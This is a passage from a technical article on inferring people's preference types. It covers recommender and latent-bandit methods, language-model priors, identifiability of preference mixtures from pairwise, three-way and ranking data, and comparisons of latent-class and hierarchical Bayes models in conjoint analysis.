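| 10,000 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 82 | 198 | 66 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 532 | 626 | 162 |
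| 1,000,000 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 39 | 22 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 43 | 70 | 39 |

With a million users, the item-based strategy is better for the first 3,000 or so recommendations, and the user-based one after that. With 10,000 users there are too few ratings to sort the items quickly, so the user-based strategy is at least as good at every length shown.

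These numbers are only illustrations, because the populations are too small for the 2025 proof. It requires more than five million users and over 2,200 user types, and the proof that no algorithm can do much better also requires more than five million item types. Karzand and Bresler chose some of the constants to simplify the mathematics, so the formulas may well hold for smaller populations, but the theorem doesn't cover a service with a handful of types.

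The model also makes optimistic assumptions about how easy types are to recognise. Users of the same type agree on every item, and any two types disagree on half of all items. If two types disagreed on only 10% of items, telling them apart would take 6.6 times as many ratings. The 2025 model also assumes that answers contain no errors, though the 2019 paper includes a version of the user-based strategy that groups people who agree on most items.

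### What early users pay for later ones

Bresler and Karzand's lower bound rests on the fact that no algorithm can predict the reaction when the first user of a type tries an unfamiliar item. If the items have no structure, the number of these trials depends on the number of user types, not the number of users. A larger population therefore spreads the same number of trials among more people.

In the model, all users start on the same day and share the burden equally. In practice people arrive over time, and the early ones bear most of it. In the accounting example, each of the 200 people interviewed in full values 16 more outcomes than a later user, which takes about 1.6 hours. These 3,200 extra assessments save the other users 156,800 assessments, or 49 for each extra one. The 200 get advice based on their own complete answers, whereas early users of a film service get worse recommendations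 with no benefit in return.

Learning types from interviews makes sense for medical decisions because a system that learned by trying out strategies would give some early patients the wrong treatment, while an interview only takes some of their time.

### Recommending before the type is known

If a service already knows its user types, it can start recommending to a new user right away and work out their type from the reactions. This is a latent bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly picks one of several options and observes only the reward from the option it picked. *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) explains that the unobserved type lets one user's rewards inform the choices made for another.

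Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Bandits Revisited*, learn the types from past data and then use a method called Thompson sampling for each new user:

1. Draw a type at random, using the current posterior probabilities.
2. Recommend the best option for that type.
3. Observe the reward and update the posterior.

If the posterior is 0.85 for type A, 0.11 for B and 0.04 for C, the system recommends type A's favourite 85% of the time. The remaining recommendations test whether the user is B or C. As the posterior concentrates on one type, the system experiments less.

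Regret now means the utility that a user loses over n recommendations, compared with always getting the best option. With K types, it is on average at most

3K + 2σ√(6K × n × log n),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The formula contains the number of types but not the number of options, so a service with five types and a million films has the same guarantee as one with five types and ten films. Without types, the worst-case regret grows at least with the square root of the number of options.

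The guarantee is weak for short series. With five types, σ = 0.5 and 500 recommendations, it allows a regret of 320. If each recommendation can add at most 1 to the regret, the largest possible regret is 500. The guarantee also assumes that the types are exactly right. If the estimated rewards can be off by up to ε, Hong and colleagues' bound for a more cautious method grows by 2nε over n recommendations, plus a term for the chance that the error is larger than ε. With ε = 0.05, 2nε is 50 over 500 recommendations, and it keeps growing for as long as the user stays.

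Their experiments show the same weakness. They grouped 1,353 users of a film-rating site into five types and simulated recommendations for 100 of them. A model of ratings they had set aside supplied the users' reactions. Using types gave good recommendations sooner than learning about each user from scratch. But the best method also allowed for uncertainty about the rewards within each type, and it helped most among the 10% of users with the worst results. In a separate test on artificial data with badly estimated types, methods that ignored types did better in the worst cases than methods that trusted them completely.

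Other work changes what the system must know in advance. *Latent Contextual Bandits and their Application to Personalized Recommendations for New Users* (2016) proves that a new user's regret grows only with the square root of the number of interactions if every user fits one of the learned types. *Latent Preference Bandits* defines types by how people rank the options, so two users can share a type even if one rates everything higher.

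*Optimal Algorithms for Latent Bandits with Cluster Structure* (2023) drops the assumption that the types are known. For m users, k options and T rounds in total, its algorithm has regret of order √((m + k) × T). Learning about each user separately would give regret of order √(m × k × T). With 10,000 users and 100 options, sharing answers reduces regret by a factor of about 10. Unlike in Bresler and Karzand's model, the system can recommend a good option to the same user repeatedly, so it doesn't have to keep testing new ones.

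### Starting without any earlier users

When a service is new, there are no earlier users' answers from which to build a prior. Arcanjo and colleagues test whether a language model can supply one for the first users. They describe the choice and the user to the model and ask it for trade-offs in familiar units. For a Swiss traveller, for example, they ask the model how many francs she would pay to save an hour. If the answer is 30, a minute of travel time counts as much as half a franc.

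The researchers convert these answers into the weights of a logit choice rule and use those weights as the mean of a Gaussian prior, which they then update with the user's actual choices. They set the spread themselves because the language model's stated ranges were far too narrow. In tests on the Swiss data, those ranges had to be about 16 times wider before the prior adapted to choices as quickly as it did with the researchers' spread.

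They compare this prior with one fitted to the choices of several hundred earlier users, and with an uninformed prior centred on zero. Each of the seven datasets has 100 test users. The table shows how often each prior predicted a user's choices correctly before seeing any of them. The last two columns give the number of surveyed users at which the fitted prior overtakes the language model's, one measured by accuracy and the other by log-loss, which also penalises misplaced confidence.

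| Choice | Uninformed | Language model | Earlier users | Worth in accuracy | Worth in log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 6 users | 10 users |
| Trips in London | 21.6% | 61.9% | 78.3% | under 6 | 18 |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% | under 2 | 7 |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.1% | 3 | 6 |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% | under 3 | 18 |
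| Beer | 35.1% | 48.2% | 54.0% | 65 | 38 |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 62.7% | 74.5% | 4 | 12 |

The language model beat the uninformed prior on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains slightly overstate its advantage, because the uninformed prior did worse than chance on the Swiss and London trips, where random guessing would be right 35% and 25% of the time. All seven datasets are also public, so the language model's training data may have included published results about them, which wouldn't exist for a new product.

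A small survey was usually enough to do better than the language model's prior. Arcanjo and colleagues traced the initial gap to the prior's mean. The mean is the model's guess at the average person's trade-offs, which a survey of a few dozen people can measure quite accurately. The advantage over the uninformed prior also faded as users made choices. For London trips, electric cars and beer, the difference in accuracy disappeared after a single choice.

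The language model added little knowledge about individual users. Leaving out the user's age, income and other details reduced accuracy on the Swiss travel, London trips and beer datasets, but slightly raised it on the other four. The comparison doesn't test utility types, because the prior learned from earlier users was a single Gaussian.

In the accounting example, even a language model that could replace 40 of the 200 full interviews would save only 40 × 16 = 640 assessments, or 1% of the total. It is mainly useful for the first few dozen users, who would otherwise get recommendations based on no information.

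## Learning types from choices, and when the choices cannot reveal them

The prenatal database held utilities that interviewers had measured one at a time. Most data about preferences are less direct. A supermarket records what its customers bought, and a company that trains a language model records which of two answers a reader preferred. The analyst has to infer both the types and their utilities from these choices. Some kinds of choice data can't reveal the types, however many people take part.

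### The latent class choice model

The standard model for this is the latent class choice model, which Kamakura and Russell proposed in 1989 for panel data (records that follow the same people over time). Everyone of a type has the same utilities and chooses by the logit rule. The probability that someone of type t picks option i from a set C is

P_t(i | C) = exp(u_t(i)) / Σ exp(u_t(j)), summed over all options j in C.

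This version sets β to 1, so a type with larger utility differences also chooses more consistently. When people choose between two options, it is the Bradley-Terry model. Unlike in the Gaussian types of Chajewska and Koller, utilities do not vary within a type, so the answers of two people of the same type differ only by chance.

Write π_t for the share of the population that belongs to type t. If a person picks i₁ from C₁, i₂ from C₂ and so on up to i_S from C_S, the likelihood of all her choices is

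L = Σ π_t × P_t(i₁ | C₁) × … × P_t(i_S | C_S), summed over all types t.

The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of L over all people. The analyst looks for the shares and utilities that make it largest, usually with expectation-maximisation.

The formula multiplies the probabilities of one person's choices for each type and then averages the products over types, because she has the same type throughout. If the data don't show which choices came from the same person, the analyst has to average over types separately for each choice, and so loses any information in the combination of one person's choices.

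The same terms give a person's type probabilities:

P(T = t | her choices) = π_t × P_t(i₁ | C₁) × … × P_t(i_S | C_S) / L.

For example, suppose there are two equally common types. Type 1 has utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for options A, B and C, and type 2 has utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Someone of type 1 picks A over B with probability 0.73, and someone of type 2 with probability 0.27. If a new user picks A over B, the probability that she is type 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.73. It rises to 0.88 if she also picks B over C, and to 0.98 if she then picks A over C.

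### Two populations with the same answers

That calculation assumes the analyst already knows the two types, but learning them from choices can be impossible. Suppose that in population 1, half the people rank A over B over C, the other half rank C over B over A, and nobody makes errors. In population 2, everyone answers at random.

| Observation | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
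| B over C | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A over C | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A over B and B over C, from the same person | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A over B and C over B, from the same person | 0 | 1/4 |
| B picked from all three | 0 | 1/3 |

If each person compares only one pair, the two populations give the same data, however many people take part. The difference still matters to an adviser, who should find out each person's type in population 1 but has nothing to find out in population 2.

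Asking each person two questions solves the problem quickly. In population 2, half of the people give a combination of answers that nobody in population 1 would give, such as A over B and C over B. The chance that none of ten people from population 2 gives such a combination is 1 in 1,024.

Telling the two populations apart takes more people when answers contain errors. If population 1 consists of the two logit types above, 61% of people give answers that point the same way (A over B and B over C, or the reverse of both), compared with 50% in population 2. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 180 people to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

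The problem also arises with uneven splits. In every pairwise comparison, two people with exactly opposite utilities together produce the same proportions as two people who answer at random, because one picks A over B as often as the other picks B over A. So a population with 70% type 1 and 30% type 2 looks the same as one with 40% type 1 and 60% who answer at random. In both, 59% of answers favour A over B and 65% favour A over C.

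### Why a choice among three options helps

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2025), Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis of Stanford University use this cancellation to prove that one pairwise comparison per person isn't enough to identify a population's preferences. They propose asking each person to pick the best of three options instead.

The last row of the table shows why this can work. People with opposite rankings both avoid the middle option, B, so their choices among three options don't cancel out. With the two logit types, 24% of people pick B, compared with 33% if everyone answered at random. Detecting this difference with the same test as before takes about 220 people, who each make only one choice and can stay anonymous.

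For the general case, Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem from econometrics by Jeremy Fox and others. Each person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of the option's known features, and the weights vary between people. One choice per person identifies the whole distribution of weights, without any assumption about the number of types, if four conditions hold:

- Each person chooses among at least three options.
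- The options a person sees don't depend on her weights.
- The features of the options vary freely over some range around zero.
- Extreme weights are rare enough. (Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.)

The third condition is hard to meet because it requires questions in which, for example, the helpfulness and style of an answer vary independently. If every helpful answer in the data is also long, no number of three-way choices will show which of the two features people like.

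The paper's subtitle, *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, also overstates the results, because Chidambaram and colleagues prove that many pairwise comparisons from each person can be enough. Under the logit rule, the log odds of picking one option over another equal the sum of the differences in their features, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature. With d features, d sufficiently different pairs give d equations, which determine the person's d weights.

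They object that the number of pairs grows with the number of features, and a realistic model of preferences over text has a great many features. The equations also require the person's choice probabilities, which an analyst can only estimate by asking about similar pairs repeatedly. But these difficulties come from learning one person's weights without using anyone else's answers. If there are only a few types, a few answers from each of many people can be enough, as in the example with populations 1 and 2.

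Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user chose once among short phrases such as "act wild and crazy". A program then inferred the types and trained a language model for each type. The table shows how often the best model for each personality ranked a pair of phrases correctly.

| Training data | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
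|---|---|---|---|
| One choice from two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| One choice from three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Types known in advance | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Three-way choices helped with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but the results stayed far below those with known types. Some of the gain may also come from each answer giving more information, since a person who picks one option from three rejects two others. The theorem guarantees success with unlimited data, but a finite dataset can fall well short, as it did in this simulation.

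### What full rankings can identify

A full ranking contains more information than a single choice, but even rankings can leave the types undetermined. The usual model of rankings, Plackett-Luce, treats a ranking as a series of logit choices in which the person picks her favourite from all the options, then her favourite from the rest, and so on.

Suppose people rank three options, and everyone likes B and C equally. The types differ only in how often they put A first.

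| | Larger type | Smaller type |
|---|---|---|
| Population 3 | 39 in 56 people, who put A first with probability 0.3 | 17 in 56 people, who put A first with probability 0.7 |
| Population 4 | 45 in 56 people, who put A first with probability 0.5 | 11 in 56 people, who put A first with probability 0.1 |

In both populations, A comes first in 42.1% of rankings, second in 30.0% and last in 27.9%. B and C are interchangeable, so each of the six possible rankings is as common in one population as in the other. One complete ranking per person therefore cannot distinguish the two populations, however many people are sampled.

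This example follows a construction from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* by Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016). They prove that a model with k types always has such ambiguous cases if people rank 2k − 1 options or fewer. For two types, four options are enough to rule out all such cases.

With more types, they prove only generic identifiability, which means that ambiguous cases may exist, but randomly drawn utilities have zero probability of producing one. The proof covers six or more options and up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! types, where m is the number of options and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

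| Options each person ranks | Ambiguous cases exist from | Generically identifiable up to |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 types | not covered |
| 6 | 4 types | 2 types |
| 8 | 5 types | 6 types |
| 10 | 6 types | 24 types |

The first row matters for a published result by Isobel Claire Gormley and Thomas Brendan Murphy, who fitted four types to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the types as voting blocs. Zhao and colleagues warn that a different set of blocs might fit the votes exactly as well. They don't show that one does, because their theorem guarantees only that some four-type populations are ambiguous.

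Fox's theorem needs only three options per question, but their features must vary from one question to the next. A survey that always shows the same three products doesn't meet this condition. Zhao and colleagues consider the same few options for everyone, which is why three options are too few in their setting.

### Assumptions that make up for missing data

Anonymous pairwise comparisons can also reveal types if the analyst assumes more about people. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that there are exactly two types and that both follow the Bradley-Terry model. The types are then generically identifiable from the pairwise proportions alone if there are at least five options.

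Four options aren't enough because there are more unknowns than pairs of options. Only differences in utility matter, so each type has one fewer unknown than there are options. The share of the first type is also unknown. With two types and four options, that makes 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 unknowns but only six pairs. With five options, there are nine unknowns and ten pairs.

This doesn't contradict Chidambaram and colleagues, who allow any distribution of preferences. It also doesn't make the types identifiable in the example with opposite types. A population with 70% type 1 and 30% type 2 has two Bradley-Terry types, and so does one with 40% type 1 and 60% who answer at random. Exact opposites are one of the special cases that generic identifiability excludes.

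Real types will rarely be exact opposites, but they may be nearly opposite, and then the data only weakly distinguish the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the analyst knows every proportion exactly.

Even detecting that there is more than one type can take a lot of data. If everyone had the same utilities, the log odds of choosing A over C would equal the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C. In the 70/30 population, 59% favour A over B and 59% favour B over C, so with a single type 68% would favour A over C, but 65% do. Detecting this gap with the same test as before takes about 7,700 answers for each of the three pairs. If people don't follow the logit rule exactly, a gap of this size might also appear with only one type.

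*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows that such assumptions can work well but are fragile. In its experiment, two simulated people compare coffees at different temperatures. One likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee, and the data don't show who made which comparison. A model that assumes one person made all the comparisons learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither of them likes.

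They then fitted a model with two types, each following the logit rule, and recovered both people's preferences from the same anonymous data. The model's assumptions were exactly right because the researchers had generated the data that way. They also had to specify the number of types in advance. The data contained over 32,000 comparisons along a single dimension, temperature.

The same method failed when Dumoulin and colleagues tried it on a language model with two simulated people, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones. They call the problem open, especially when the data don't identify the people. More generally, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous preferences can't reveal even the population's average utilities.

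### Whether disagreement persists

Before looking for types, an analyst may want to know whether people really disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) addresses this question without assuming the logit rule or any particular number of types. Suppose that 70% of answers to a question favour option A over option B. There are at least three explanations:

| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice | People say "no preference" if allowed |
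|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always prefer A and 30% always prefer B | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer A and 60% have no preference | 42% | 30% | 60% |

The third explanation assumes that people with no preference toss a fair coin when they have to choose. Anonymous forced choices give only the first column of percentages, which is the same in every row. Filling in the other columns requires a repeated question and a "no preference" option.

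Saravanan and colleagues measure persistent disagreement by a quantity τ. Let m be the probability that a person picks A minus the probability that she picks B. Then τ is the variance of m across people. They prove that

τ = 2 × (share of disagreements between two people − share of disagreements between one person's two answers).

This gives 0.84, 0 and 0.24 for the three explanations. Without repeated questions, the analyst can conclude from the 70% only that τ is between 0 and 0.84, and that between 0% and 60% of responses are really "no preference".

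The formula assumes that a person's second answer is independent of her first, given her preferences. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, her random errors will look like firm preferences and the formula will overestimate τ. Asking the question again much later would help, but her preferences may have changed by then.

The method also needs a fair number of repeats. Saravanan and colleagues simulated questions with low and high τ, and with few and many "no preference" responses. They report that only combining repeats with a "no preference" option reliably identified the kind of question. They used at most 64 repeated questions and 64 answers with the extra option, alongside 512 ordinary answers. By a rough calculation, 64 repeats would still overstate the disagreement enough to cross their threshold of 0.15 on about one in seven evenly split questions with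 a τ of 0.02. Their formal guarantee for a single question, with a 5% chance of error, requires about 9,100 repeats and 36,000 ordinary answers, though these are worst-case figures.

A high τ also doesn't show that there are types, because it would be equally high if everyone's preferences differed slightly along a continuous range. Saravanan and colleagues add that lasting disagreement can come from different interpretations of the task. One reader may always choose the shorter answer because she likes short answers, and another because she thinks the instructions asked for them.

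### Caring less or answering carelessly

Even complete data about a person's choices leave one ambiguity. In the logit rule, β and the utilities appear only as a product, so halving β has the same effect as halving all the utilities. Compare three users:

| User | Utilities of A, B, C | β | Picks A over B | Picks A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 73% | 88% |
| Fay, who cares half as much | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 62% | 73% |
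| Gia, who is careless | 2, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 62% | 73% |

Fay and Gia choose exactly alike. Repeated questions, three-way choices and full rankings can't separate them, because the probability of each answer depends only on the product. The identifiability theorems above also concern this product.

A latent class choice model will therefore put Fay and Gia in the same type and may put Eva in another, even though Eva and Gia want the same things equally strongly. An analyst who finds one type with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and another with 1, 0.5 and 0 may have found two levels of attention instead of two kinds of taste. Different levels of attention can't explain types that rank the options differently, since a positive β can't reverse a preference.

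When the adviser is choosing for one person, the confusion does little harm. Doubling all of Fay's utilities doesn't change which plan is best for her. The confusion matters when the adviser adds up utilities across people, for instance to choose one product for everyone. People who choose carefully then count for more than people who choose carelessly, even if their preferences are no stronger. It also matters when the adviser weighs a better decision against the burden of another question, because the size of the improvement depends on the scale of the utilities.

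To separate the two, a questionnaire needs something whose utility the analyst knows or is willing to assume. Suppose each euro is worth one unit of utility to both Fay and Gia, and A now costs one euro more than B. Gia finds the two offers equally good, so she picks A 50% of the time. Fay finds A only half a unit better than B, which isn't worth the extra euro to her, so she picks A 38% of the time. This comparison can mislead if money isn't worth the same to both of them.

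The standard gamble solves the problem similarly, by fixing the utilities of its two reference outcomes. A patient's inconsistency then shows up in β instead of in her utilities, as long as death is equally bad for everyone.

Similar caution applies to methods that fit a separate scale for each comparison when training language models. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits such a scale but doesn't treat it as a measure of annotators' errors, because some disagreement reflects legitimate differences in preferences.

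### What a questionnaire needs

The easiest precaution is to record which answers came from the same person. A code number is enough, so people needn't give their names. Deleting these codes from a dataset with several answers per person makes it much less useful for finding types.

Each person should then answer at least three different questions. With two yes/no questions and two types, there are five unknowns (the share of one type and four answer probabilities), but the frequencies of the four possible answer combinations provide only three independent numbers. With three questions, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers. Assuming the logit rule can reduce the number of unknowns, but having three answers from each person also guards against that rule being wrong. More than two types will generally require more questions.

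If a survey can get only one response from each person, it should ask for more than a pairwise comparison. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) lists several formats that identify two Plackett-Luce types over four or more options:

- each person's top three, in order;
- the top two from some people and pairwise comparisons from others;
- single choices from sets of two, three and four options;
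- rankings of four options at a time.

The third format is probably the easiest for people, since nobody has to rank anything. Someone who sees four options just picks one.

The survey should also show many different products, with features that don't always occur together, so that the analyst can estimate how much each feature matters to each type. And the analyst shouldn't choose questions using information about people that the survey doesn't record. If a shop shows expensive coffee mainly to customers whom the staff judge to be rich, the purchases will reflect both the customers' tastes and the staff's judgement. An adaptive interview like the one described earlier avoids this problem as long as the analyst keeps all the answers, because each question depended only on the answers before it.

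For a service with a few types of user, eight questions per person could cover most of this. The first five could compare different pairs of options, and the sixth could offer a choice among three. The seventh could repeat the first, to measure consistency, and the eighth could add a price to one of the earlier pairs. A "no preference" button on every question would add no time, though some people may press it to finish sooner.

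## Whether types or continuous variation describe people better

Even with ideal data, an analyst has to decide how to describe the differences between people. People might fall into a few types, or they might vary continuously, as they do in height. The choice matters for short interviews because the description serves as the prior.

Most of the comparisons come from market research, particularly conjoint analysis, in which people rate or choose between products that combine features in different ways. The analyst then estimates how much weight each person gives each feature.

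### Four descriptions of the same people

The simplest description divides people into a few types and gives everyone in a type the same weights, as in the latent class choice model. Hierarchical Bayes instead assumes that everyone's weights come from one continuous distribution, usually a single bell curve. It estimates the distribution and each person's weights together, and shrinks those weights towards the average. Chajewska, Koller and Parr used a distribution of this kind, a single Gaussian prior.

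A mixture of Gaussians, like Chajewska and Koller's model, combines types with continuous variation. A Dirichlet process mixture also leaves the number of types open. If n people have already been sorted and n_k of them belong to type k, the next person belongs to type k with probability n_k/(n + α) and starts a new type with probability α/(n + α). The analyst can choose the constant α or estimate it.

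An example shows what each description predicts for a user who has answered three questions. Suppose a gym raises a hotel's rating by an average of 6 points for half of the population and 2 points for the other half, with a standard deviation of 1 within each type. Each answer gives the user's own figure plus an error with a standard deviation of 2. For the Dirichlet process mixture, suppose there are 49 earlier users of each type and α = 2, so a new user has a 2% prior probability of starting a new type. The new type's mean is drawn from a bell curve centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 3.

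| Description | Answers average 5 | Answers average 8 | Answers average 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers alone | 5.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Two identical types | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| One bell curve | 4.8 | 7.2 | 10.3 |
| Two types with variation | 5.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Dirichlet process mixture | 5.2 | 6.9 | 10.3 |

With identical types, no estimate can be higher than 6. The Dirichlet process mixture agrees with the ordinary mixture about the first two users. For the third, it gives a 71% probability that she belongs to a new type, so its estimate depends more on her own answers.

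Users like the third are rare in this population. The next table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error across all users, assuming the analyst knows the population exactly.

| Number of answers | Her answers alone | Two identical types | One bell curve | Two types with variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

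After one answer, using other people's data reduces the error by about a quarter, almost regardless of how the analyst models those people. After ten answers, the model that treats people of the same type as identical is clearly the worst. Its error stays near 1, the standard deviation within a type, because it ignores differences within types however many questions the user answers. The bell curve has the wrong shape for this population, but its error is never much larger than that of the correct mixture.

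### Tests on simulated and real consumers

*Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models* (Andrews, Ansari and Currim, 2002) compared hierarchical Bayes with a model that treats people of the same type as identical. The researchers tested both on 128 artificial populations of 150 consumers. Each population contained two or three types, with some variation within each type. Every consumer rated 18 or 27 products with six features, and the researchers measured how far each method's estimated weights were from the true ones.

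The typical error was 0.297 for identical types and 0.326 for hierarchical Bayes. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and the two predicted new ratings about equally well. A separate model for each consumer had an error of 0.784, and a single set of weights for everyone had an error of 1.134. The separate models fitted the original ratings best, but largely because they fitted the noise in those ratings.

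The similar averages conceal some differences between conditions:

| Condition | Identical types | Hierarchical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Two types | 0.283 | 0.295 |
| Three types | 0.310 | 0.356 |
| Types close together | 0.287 | 0.268 |
| Types far apart | 0.306 | 0.383 |
| Error is 5% of the variation in ratings | 0.279 | 0.237 |
| Error is 35% of the variation in ratings | 0.314 | 0.415 |

Hierarchical Bayes did better when the ratings were accurate, and identical types did better when they were noisy or the types were far apart.

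The design favoured models that treat everyone in a type as identical. The variance within types was 0.05 or 0.10, about 6% of the variation between consumers overall. Even someone who knew every type's mean and every consumer's type would have had errors of 0.22 and 0.32, the standard deviations within types. The fitted types had errors of 0.26 and 0.33, close to the best such a model could do. They also made unusual consumers look more ordinary, because their estimates for individuals covered a range of 2.0 on average, compared with 2.9 for hierarchical Bayes and 3.2 for the true weights.

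Chen, Iyengar and Iyengar (2017), in *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, ran similar simulations with within-type variances of up to 1. They also tested a mixture of Gaussians and a new method of their own. The table shows the errors for populations with two types, 18 ratings per person and the larger of two levels of rating error. (The researchers used a method other than hierarchical Bayes to fit the single continuous distribution.)

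| Variance within types | Standard deviation within types | Identical types | One continuous distribution | Mixture of Gaussians | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The error from treating everyone within a type as identical again follows the standard deviation within types almost exactly. This model does better than one continuous distribution only when the within-type variance is below 0.20. At 0.20, differences within types make up roughly 30% of all the variation between people in these simulations. This is a useful rule of thumb, although the crossover will depend on how many questions people answer and how noisy their answers are.

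The mixture of Gaussians has the correct form for these populations, yet it did worst when people of the same type differed little. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its priors, which didn't pull the estimates for people of the same type close enough together.

Their own method gives each person two sets of weights, one personal and one for her type. It minimises the sum of three penalties:

- the misfit between her personal weights and her answers;
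- the distance between her personal weights and her type's weights;
- λ times the distance between the type weights of every pair of people.

The third penalty makes many people's type weights exactly equal, and people with equal weights form a type. Suppose two people have a single weight each, with best-fitting values of 1 and 2. As λ increases, the values of a and b that minimise (a − 1)² + (b − 2)² + λ|a − b| move towards each other until they meet at λ = 1. If the best-fitting values were 1 and 6, they would meet only at λ = 5. A moderate λ therefore merges similar people but not different ones. The program then fits a continuous distribution within each type. It tries many settings, including one that puts everybody in a single type, and keeps the one that best predicts answers left out of the fitting.

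Chen and colleagues also compared the four methods on real surveys. For computers, the table shows how often each method correctly predicted which of four new products a person would rate highest. For hotels and phone plans, it shows the share of new choices predicted correctly.

| Survey | Identical types | One continuous distribution | Mixture of Gaussians | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 180 people | 59% | 69% | 67% | 71% |
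| Hotels, 188 people | 59% | 61% | 64% | 63% |
| Phone plans, 72 people | 59% | 62% | 64% | 63% |

Identical types had the lowest hit rate every time, while a single continuous distribution was always within about three percentage points of the best method. Identical types did better on the hotel data when the researchers scored the probabilities that each method gave to the actual choices. Each person in these surveys supplied 10 to 16 answers for fitting, enough to reveal differences within a type. With only three questions, identical types would probably be at less of a disadvantage.

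Hierarchical Bayes did even better in later simulations that used choices instead of ratings. In 240 artificial data sets with two to four types, it used a single bell curve and recovered people's weights with smaller errors than a mixture of Gaussians, a Dirichlet process mixture or a model that treated everyone within a type as identical. The Gaussian and Dirichlet process mixtures often found too many types and overfitted.

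A single bell curve can work well even when people fall into several types, because it is only the prior, and each user's answers then adjust the estimate. In the hotel example, users whose three answers average 2 get an estimate of 2.4, and users whose answers average 6 get 5.6. The estimates for the whole population would therefore still have two peaks, slightly closer together than the real ones.

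Results from real choices favour flexible models more than the simulations do. On eleven conjoint data sets, a Dirichlet process mixture predicted the largest share of choices every time, with hierarchical Bayes second on average. Real preferences may have long tails or odd shapes that the simulations left out. The mixture could predict better simply because it fits those shapes, even if the population contains no real groups.

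### How a continuous population produces several types

Suppose people differ smoothly in how much they would pay for a hotel with a gym. About 37% would pay more than €10 extra, 37% of those would pay more than €20, and so on. The average is €10, and no gap divides people into groups.

A single Gaussian fits this population badly because the distribution isn't symmetric. An analyst could fit two instead, one for the 63% of people below €10, who average €4.20, and one for the 37% above, who average €20. This raises the log-likelihood by at least 0.14 per person. The analyst might well call the two types "indifferent guests" and "gym enthusiasts", although the boundary between them is arbitrary.

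The usual safeguard against unnecessary types is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L,

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of people and L the likelihood. The model with the lowest BIC wins. A second Gaussian adds three parameters (a mean, a variance and a share of the population), so it has to raise the log-likelihood by 1.5 × ln n. For a sample of 51 people, the size of the prenatal database, that is 5.9, and the two types would gain at least 7.3 on average. With 1,000 people, the gain is at least 143 and the requirement is only 10.4. More data therefore makes the false conclusion more certain.

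Andrews and colleagues used BIC to choose the number of identical types in their 128 populations and in 16 others with only one type:

| True number of types | BIC chose 1 | BIC chose 2 | BIC chose 3 | BIC chose 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 42 | 14 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 15 |

BIC found the right number of types in 95 of the 144 cases and never chose too few. But it split 12 of the 16 one-type populations into several types. Andrews and colleagues don't necessarily regard the extra types as overfitting, because they can help represent variation within the real types. That is a good reason to keep them in a model that predicts preferences, but a manager who designed a product for each type would be designing for groups that don't exist.

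Psychologists have argued about the same problem in growth mixture models, which sort people by how they change over time. Bauer and Curran showed in 2003 that a model with several groups can look optimal when the population contains only one group and the data aren't normally distributed. *Mixture class recovery* describes this result as troubling. *Observations on the Use of Growth Mixture Models in Psychological Research* (2008) argues that in many applications there are probably no real groups. The fitted groups then approximate a continuum, which can be useful but can also mislead.

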